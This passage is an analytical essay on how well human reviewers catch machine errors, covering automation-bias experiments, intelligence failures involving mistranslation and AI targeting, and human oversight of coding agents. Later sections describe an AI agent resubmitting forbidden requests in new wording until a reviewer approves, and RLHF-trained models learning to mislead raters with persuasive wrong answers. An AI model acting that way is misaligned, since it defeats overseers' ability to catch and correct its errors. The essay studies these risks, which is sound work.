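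The possible role of skill matters to an intelligence agency at least as much as the role of training in AI. If people resist wrong advice mainly because they can do the task themselves, an analyst who cannot read Persian will remain vulnerable to bad translations however much they learn about language models.

The test could not measure omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong identifications might still overlook an aircraft that the software did not flag.

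### AI search in military intelligence

The students in the simulator did better with an unreliable aid than without one, and the same may be true of people doing intelligence analysis. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked 29 German soldiers to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun. Most or all of the soldiers were studying for a master's degree in intelligence. They had 30 minutes and 50 news articles that mentioned poison gas in Syria, only about a third of which were directly useful.

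Fourteen of the 29 participants used a program whose AI answered questions and cited its sources, summarised articles, and labelled names, places, organisations and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts had done the same task without AI or a time limit, and their answers set the standard for marking.

The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the others. Their estimates of how likely various claims were also came somewhat closer to the experts'. The advantage was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. For questions that needed an argument, the soldiers with AI scored higher on average, but the differences could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

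Both groups, with and without AI, did worse on later questions because they were running out of time, so AI probably helped partly by letting people get through more of the material. That would help an analyst with a deadline. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than the others, which is mildly reassuring, since their better scores might have justified more confidence.

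Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. The AI search answered both questions wrongly. The language model looked for a passage that could answer the question and always found one. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers accepted these answers, so the experiment shows that AI improved the overall score but not how often people caught its mistakes. A repeat of the experiment with more such questions could measure both. One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, which is another reason to repeat it.

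### What analysts say about trust

Interviews can reveal problems that a 30-minute experiment would miss, such as those that emerge after years of using a system. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) analysed 30 incidents in which American intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI system. These professionals often judged a system by the people involved with it. Some trusted a system more because experienced analysts had helped design it, and others trusted one less because they thought inexperienced staff had labelled its training data. In one case, the people labelling the data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know".

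Two people had lost trust because their colleagues could no longer tell when the AI was wrong. One said the specialists who were supposed to oversee it "aren't able to pick out errors" because they no longer had to think critically about the work. If that is right, a reviewer's catch rate could fall over the years even if the machine stayed the same. Two accounts are not enough to show how common this is, but an agency could check for it by testing its reviewers every year on the same kind of task without the machine.

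Another person said that analysts took a month or longer to reach an answer that the AI had estimated much sooner. By then, people had "already latched on to the AI output", and the analysts had to ask them to tell their bosses that the earlier figure was wrong. A careful check may therefore come too late to change the decision. An agency could reduce this problem by withholding the AI's figure until somebody had checked it, but it would then lose the speed it bought the system for.

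Analysts also trusted an AI more when someone who had not used it reached the same conclusion. This is a sensible way to judge a system, as long as the other person worked independently.

### People who ignore good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that following it would give better results. It matters here because a reviewer who rejects everything makes no commission errors.

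In an invented example, an analyst answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 30% of the questions, and the AI is right in three-quarters of those cases. The table shows the analyst's final accuracy if the analyst cannot tell which disagreements the AI got wrong.

| What the analyst does in a disagreement | Wrong AI advice accepted | Final accuracy |
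|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 75% |
| Accepts the AI's answer half the time | 50% | 82.5% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 100% | 90% |

The middle column counts only cases in which the analyst was right and the AI contradicted them. If an experiment reported only these cases, the most accurate policy would appear to show the most automation bias. To exceed 90% accuracy, the analyst needs a way to recognise the AI's mistakes, such as access to the original text.

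People seem to stop using tools after seeing them make mistakes. In the German experiment, three soldiers had planned to use the automatic labels to find relevant articles but gave up after seeing errors such as a person labelled as a place. This may have been a good decision, since other functions did the same job better. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024) quotes a user whose trust in an AI never recovered after an incident, partly because the AI's reports made relevant information hard to find. The user spent hours a day going through the reports and began to use the system less.

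Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of algorithm aversion than of automation bias. They classed 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians' as cases of rejecting correct advice. These figures seem far too high. The number of rounds they counted is about the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If those rounds were counted, someone who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer would be classed as having rejected the advice.

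The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of those with correct advice. People are unlikely to have refused nine out of ten correct suggestions, so in most of these rounds they probably did not need to change their answer. The finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms is therefore unreliable. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

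### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka's report describes a second simulator experiment that tested several remedies on 144 students. All of them had the automated aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Half of the simulated crews had one person and half had two. Each crew received one of three kinds of training, and half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

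Only the training made a significant difference to commission errors.

| What the researchers told students | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 | 45% |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in two specific ways, and must check | 2.59 | 57% |

Explaining the errors to students worked better than ordering them to check. An agency could easily include such an explanation in the training for any new system. But even these students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after a warning about exactly that mistake. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for months. Skitka also does not report how often students ignored correct instructions, so the warning may have made them more suspicious of everything and raised their false rejection rate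 too.

The training did not reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), regardless of what the researchers told them. A reminder to verify the aid's instructions can hardly help when the aid gives no instruction about an event.

Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed only about 10%. One reason may be that the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Another may be that people often make less effort when they share responsibility. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it does not support the idea that a second reviewer will catch most of what the first one misses. A second reviewer who works without seeing the machine's advice might do better,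 but this experiment did not test that.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Either way, an agency that makes reviewers sign a form saying they are responsible should not assume they will feel responsible.

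The remedy for omission errors with the best evidence is to make monitoring a person's only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient under that condition. An agency could set aside time for some analysts to read a sample of the items its detector discards, without also having to clear alerts. This might work less well than in the laboratory, because relevant items are so rare among those discarded.

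## Documented failures in intelligence and security work

Publicly known failures cannot show what share of machine errors reviewers catch, because agencies seldom publish their catches. Researchers running an experiment know where the errors are, but the public mostly hears about real errors that nobody caught, or that somebody caught so late that people talked to journalists. Suppose one agency's machines make 10,000 errors a year and its reviewers catch 99.9% of them, while another's make 20 and its reviewers catch half. Each agency misses ten errors, so a newspaper that uncovered them all would report as many failures at the first agency as at the second.

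Published cases also over-represent false alarms, because a man whom the police wrongly arrest can complain, while a threat hidden by a mistranslation may never come to light. Cases are more useful for showing who handled a particular error, what information they had, and what, if anything, stopped it. Even that depends on the quality of the account, and some of the best-known accounts rely on anonymous sources.

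### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

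The officers who received the report were therefore used to relying on this kind of document. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Good English similarly makes a mistranslation look reliable. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, some readers would presumably have asked to see the evidence.

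The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called the operation off.

The published accounts don't explain why the officials looked again. If a standing procedure requires someone to re-examine the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though very late. If they looked again only because one officer happened to be suspicious, a similar report might get through next time.

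It is also unclear whether anyone besides the analyst could have caught the error earlier. The analyst had the information about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. In the process that the NSA's newsletter described in 2003, senior reporters and the linguists who had handled the original would also have checked the draft. The accounts of the ship report don't mention anyone in those roles, though there may have been someone.

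Nearly all of this comes from four people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages of CNN's article in which two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

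The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, which supplied the information about the manifest, did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also did not immediately respond. The other outlets were all repeating CNN, so they add no independent evidence.

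Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Warner sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the senators' letter cites only public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The senators also wanted standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", a level of accuracy that no group of reviewers in the experiments described earlier came close to reaching.

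Even if CNN's account is entirely accurate, it doesn't establish how much of the error was the chatbot's fault. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry that would have misled a person too. American intelligence was also wrong about a Chinese ship in 1993, when the United States accused the *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran and inspectors who searched the ship in Saudi Arabia found none. Determining whether AI makes such mistakes more likely would require the error rates of cargo reports written with and without it, and nobody has published either.

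### The "good morning" arrest, 2017

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Illit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. According to Gizmodo, they released him after several hours.

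The police have confirmed only part of this. A spokeswoman told The Times of Israel that officers had arrested the man "on suspicion of incitement" and released him shortly afterwards (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, 2017). The translation error is a plausible explanation for the arrest, but the details about it come from the newspaper Haaretz, and Ynet reported at the time that the police would neither confirm nor deny them.

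Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes Haaretz as saying that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. If that is right, the officers skipped a check that would have taken seconds, and many people in Israel can read Arabic. Arabic speakers told the newspaper that anyone who knew the language could see that the translation was wrong. Intelligence analysts may not report from a machine translation until a linguist has verified the text, but these officers apparently relied on an unverified one to make an arrest.

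The officers were also looking at the photograph, which showed the man beside a bulldozer at his workplace. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reports that the bulldozer especially worried them because Palestinians had used bulldozers in earlier attacks. The scene was ordinary, but the words "attack them" made the man look like a threat. Context such as a photograph normally helps a reader spot a mistranslation, but here it made the mistranslation easier to believe.

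A second machine translation might not have helped. The Hebrew and English versions used different verbs, but both were hostile, so an officer who compared them would have found more reason for alarm. Both versions came from the same company's software, which presumably mistranslated the same Arabic word each time.

The officers should have been more careful because real threats are rare. As in alert triage, harmless posts outnumber threats by so much that a translator can be very accurate overall and its output can still be a poor basis for an arrest.

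### Online translation in refugee vetting

In the United States, an immigration agency gave its officers written instructions to use machine translation. Torbati (2019), in the ProPublica article *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators*, described an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides whether to admit refugees. The manual told officers that free online services from companies such as Google, Yahoo and Bing were the most efficient way to translate refugees' social media posts, and it included step-by-step instructions for using Google Translate.

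The evidence for this practice is better than for the ship report because it is the agency's own manual. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, obtained the manual through a public records request. The agency defended looking at public social media posts as a common-sense part of vetting. Google warned users that the service was not meant to replace human translators.

The manual documents a weak point in the review process, but it does not prove that any mistranslation led to a wrong decision about a refugee. An officer who followed it would be like a scanning analyst who cannot read the original, except that no language analyst would review the material next unless the officer asked for one.

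In ProPublica's example of what such an officer might see, a university teacher of Urdu read a post as a fond remark that the writer's parents had given plenty of spankings and plenty of love. Google's translation described a beating that was too big and love that was too windy. The English is obviously garbled, so the officer at least has a reason to ask for help, which a fluent mistranslation like "attack them" would not provide.

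A mistranslation could lead the officer to hold a harmless joke against a family or to miss a real threat. A refugee who is refused because of a mistranslated post may never learn that the post played any part, in which case they cannot point out the mistake. The agency could have measured the problem cheaply by having people who knew the languages retranslate a few hundred posts that officers had already judged.

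### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

Reviewers can also fail because they have too little time, or because the check they are told to make could not reveal most errors. This is the central allegation in Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

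According to these officers, software called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved its wide use in selecting targets.

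One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and that as a human he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Officers said the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Most of these people were presumably men, so the check would not have caught the mistake.

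An invented example shows how little such a check can do. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that the only women marked are 15 of those 100. A reviewer who removes every woman leaves 85 wrongly marked men among 985 people, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.6%. More reviewers making the same check would not lower it further, however careful they were.

More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at other evidence. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take almost 6,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work. An army could find the staff for that, but it would lose some of the speed it adopted the software to gain.

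The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

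The two accounts conflict on what the software does. They conflict less than they first seem to on the checks, because the military's statement describes the rule and the officers describe what they say they did. An army can require an independent examination, and its officers, under pressure, can still spend 20 seconds on one. Neither side has published records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they opened and how many targets they rejected, which would largely settle the matter.

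The figure of 90% also comes only from the unnamed officers. If it is accurate, it is the system's precision as judged by its own users, who may have shared the assumptions built into it about who counts as a militant. A reviewer told that the system is right nine times in ten may feel safe accepting its output. That would be reasonable for sorting messages, where a false positive wastes a translator's time, but it is much harder to defend when a false positive may kill someone and their family.

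### A correction that never reached the database

In late February 2026, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. An analyst seems to have caught the error years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what went wrong.

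American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become an elementary school. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the analyst's note never reached the commanders.

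In an experiment, researchers would have credited this analyst with a catch, but here it did no good because the people who relied on the record never saw it. The later reviewers may have checked the file they had very carefully. Target vetting, a further check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional, and it is unclear whether anybody carried it out.

The senators' letter about the ship also cites this strike as a case in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The US military used AI on a large scale to select targets in this war. Anthropic's model Claude, working inside a Palantir system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The Decoder's account does not show that AI picked the school, and the failures it describes would have misled a human planner just as easily. Some targeting experts hope software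 could help by comparing the target database with public maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to examine.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

The most consequential failure of this kind did not involve AI. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, which had not happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and within days Congress passed a resolution that he and his successor used as authority for the Vietnam War.

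In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), a classified article that the NSA released in 2005, agency historian Robert Hanyok re-examined the intercepts and reconstructed two errors in the signals intelligence. The first came before the supposed attack, when a listening post in South Vietnam warned that North Vietnamese boats were preparing for an operation, possibly against the destroyers. Hanyok concluded that the North Vietnamese navy was busy that night salvaging boats damaged on August 2. The warning reached the *Maddox*, so its crew was expecting an attack as they watched their radar and sonar in bad weather.

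Within hours, Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene and the person best placed to review the evidence, warned Washington that many of the radar contacts and torpedoes seemed doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action.

A second intercept helped to overcome these doubts. In the NSA's translation, the North Vietnamese reported that they had shot at American aircraft and "sacrificed two ships", which seemed to be their own account of the battle. Hanyok found that an American field station had translated what appears to be the same passage differently, as a loss of two comrades. He also concluded that the NSA's version combined two separate messages and described the fighting of August 2. Two of the five pieces of evidence that persuaded Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that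 the attack was real came from intercepts.

Martindale and Carpuat hoped to warn analysts of possible errors by showing them two translations, which could reveal disagreements like the one between "ships" and "comrades". The officials in Washington saw only one translation and could not read Vietnamese. The translation was fluent and matched what the destroyers had already reported.

They also saw only part of the intelligence. Hanyok found that the NSA had not passed on most of the relevant intercepts, and that these would have shown them no attack had taken place. He believed that staff had at first made honest mistakes and had then deliberately selected and altered material to support the original claim. He found no evidence that they did so on political orders. Other people can check the mistranslation and the omissions against the released documents, but the motive is Hanyok's inference.

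In this case, the selection of intercepts probably did more harm than the translation. A careful reader in Washington who distrusted the phrase about two ships could have asked for the original, but would not have known to ask for intercepts the NSA had not mentioned. Even the translation can no longer be checked, because Hanyok could not find the original Vietnamese text in the agency's files.

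## What carries over to human oversight of AI

Most people who check AI output work outside intelligence. They include programmers reading code that a model wrote, doctors editing a drafted note, and office workers supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account. The results on analysts and translators apply to them only as far as their working conditions are similar. The table compares the two tasks on five points.

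| | Analyst scanning machine translation | Person overseeing present AI | Oversight of AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against a source | Cannot read the original | Can often run the code or open the web page, given time | Usually easier |
| How common errors are | Common in translations of informal text | Common for small faults, rare for dangerous actions | Harder for the errors that matter most |
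| Whether errors are independent of the reviewer's judgment | Mostly, since nobody trains the system to convince the reader | Less so, since training on approval can favour convincing errors | Harder |
| Learning the truth later | Seldom | Often for broken code, seldom for leaked data or bad advice | Usually easier |
| Who pays for a miss | Mostly other people | Sometimes the reviewer, often other people | Slightly easier |

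### Checking against a source

A programmer can read and run the code under review, so they are in roughly the same position as a language analyst who has the Persian text. A doctor who treated the patient also knows much of what the note should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. By comparison, unaided translators fixed only 44% of planted errors. The review warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't there.

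Doctors can also catch details that a model has made up. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one such error, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the one who left it in had the least experience. A single error can't establish a catch rate, but the result fits the better performance of translators and subject experts who know the material.

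Agents are harder to check because the evidence is scattered through a long record of plans, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant ordering pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

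The team then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A procedure that looks sensible seems to reassure these reviewers much as good English reassures someone reading a mistranslation.

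### Rare dangers among routine requests

Ordinary faults in AI-written code are common. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and another in which 12.1% of Python files had at least one detectable weakness. A programmer who regularly reviews such code has good reason to expect faults.

Dangerous actions by agents are much rarer, so reviewers face the same difficulty as people searching for rare threats. But people who supervise an agent get used to approving its requests, whereas people who sort security alerts get used to dismissing them. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

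Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when reviewing permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers thought they were in a general study of coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that sorts commands into safe and risky blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

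The published counts also show that adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too, so human review would have added very little where it was needed.

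Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. The 89% is also less informative because the article does not give the classifier's false rejection rate. But these limitations do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, and the experiments on rare targets give reason to expect such a fall.

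Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may often reject a plan because they want something different, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does suggest that people will read proposals if they see only a few, and if the proposals are about what they want done rather than the wording of a computer command.

### Finding out later, and paying for a miss

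Unlike a scanning analyst, a programmer often learns of an error because the program breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects reviewing by having 36 programmers use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

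Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects (39%), close to the rate for unaided translators. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

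After three tasks, all participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. This is encouraging, but practice may account for some of the gain because there was no control group that didn't see its results.

A visible failure had a shorter effect. In two other tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if it is roughly right, occasional visible failures will not keep a reviewer alert for long.

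Skill in Python mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the West Point cadets' results also suggest that people resist a machine's errors mainly when they can do the task themselves.

Programmers do not learn about every error. A program that leaks customers' details may run for years without any visible problem, and a reader who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never trace the result back to the advice. People overseeing AI get no more feedback on errors of this kind than intelligence analysts get on theirs.

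A developer whose agent deletes the wrong folder suffers the consequences, and so has more reason to check than an analyst whose mistakes harm someone else. This seems to affect how closely people check. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said they checked important work closely and let unimportant work through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

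Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who limited beforehand what an agent could do, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises this oversight as consisting, in practice, of spot checks and rules of thumb. Spot checks can be a sensible use of time when errors do little harm, but the developer who decides whether to check also wants the task finished, and a security hole mostly harms the program's users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations assign oversight to someone who does not benefit when the output is approved.

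### One output, or as many as it takes

Suppose 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and its reviewers perform like the translators. Assume also that every attempted repair succeeds and that reviewers add no errors of their own. If they repair 44% of the errors, as translators without highlights did, 5% × 0.56 = 2.8% of the outputs stay wrong. If they repair 60%, about the rate with highlights, 2.0% stay wrong. Review helps in both cases, but most of the accuracy comes from the system.

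This calculation assumes that the system produces one output per task and that somebody uses it. But people who don't like an AI's answer often ask for another, which takes almost no effort. On a hard task, this can make the review ineffective.

Suppose 90% of a system's attempts at a task are bad, and the reviewer catches 60% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On a single attempt, there are three possible results:

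- The reviewer accepts a bad output, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.
- The reviewer accepts a good output, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%.
- The reviewer rejects the output, which happens in the remaining 54.5% of cases.

If the reviewer keeps requesting outputs until one passes, the third result is no longer possible. The chance that the accepted output is bad is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.095), or 79%. The next table shows how the chance reaches that level.

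| Attempts allowed | Ends with a bad output | Ends with a good output | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. The 79% is the residual error rate, which is the same for any output this reviewer accepts on this task, even on the first attempt. The user always ends up with an accepted output if attempts are unlimited, but usually ends up with none after a single attempt, and a bad output that nobody uses does no harm.

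To bring the share of bad outputs among those accepted down to 10% through greater care alone, the reviewer would need to catch almost 99% of the bad outputs. It is easier to limit the number of attempts and to treat several rejections in a row as evidence that the system can't do the task. For example, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent usually tries another way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

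An AI agent could also resubmit a forbidden request in different words. If a reviewer has a 40% chance of approving each version, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval in five requests is 92%. Real decisions are probably not independent, because a reviewer who has refused a request once is likely to recognise it again. That protection weakens if different people handle the requests.

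Analysts rarely face this problem with translations, because they see one or two versions of a message and do not keep requesting new ones until one seems credible. An analyst who did that would be choosing a translation for being believable, whether or not it was accurate.

### When approval shapes the errors

Developers usually train neural translation systems to reproduce human translations, and nobody rewards the systems for getting mistranslations, such as 400 for 40, past an analyst. If analysts catch a certain share of these mistranslations in one sample, they therefore have a fair chance of catching a similar share in the next.

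Developers commonly train language models further on human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If a wrong answer convinces the raters, they rate it as highly as a right one.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 contain mistakes that a reviewer always notices and 10 contain mistakes the reviewer never notices, so the catch rate is 75%. The reviewer also accepts all 60 right answers, which means that 10 of the 70 accepted answers, or 14%, are wrong. Developers then train the model to produce only answers like the ones the reviewer accepted.

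Training has lowered the model's error rate from 40% to 14% by removing the mistakes the reviewer could catch. The reviewer notices none of the remaining mistakes, so 14% of the answers the reviewer accepts are still wrong. The outcome could be worse if convincing wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, because training would then make those wrong answers more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real reviewers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

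For the questions, the researchers trained models on two kinds of predicted approval, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because their reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After this training, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The table gives catch rates calculated from the published figures.

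| Task and source of approval | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The reviewers did not put in less effort. After training, the models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more persuasive made-up evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the reviewers wrote, even though training had not used those tests.

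Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering model had seen only the beginning of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that predicted approval had not seen the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

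Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with these faults corrected and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining approval at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but there was still no such trade-off. Part of the original result may therefore be specific to the older model. They did not repeat the tests on people or the other two experiments, though they found that training had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

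They still accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. They dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Together, the two papers suggest that its strength depends on whether the rater can check the answer. The original models learned to persuade when they could not find the right answer and the rater could not recognise it. When the model and the rater both had the full passage, being right was the easier way to win approval.

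Access to a source is therefore important during training as well as during review. Many current uses of AI resemble the faulty experiment more than the corrected one, because the user who clicks "thumbs up" has not read the documents behind the answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve an agent's plans quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which lead to more quick approvals. They present this as a risk but do not measure it.

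An organisation that reviews AI output should therefore not assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after a model update. The same applies to an intelligence agency that replaces older translation software with a language model trained on human ratings.

### When a person improves on the AI alone

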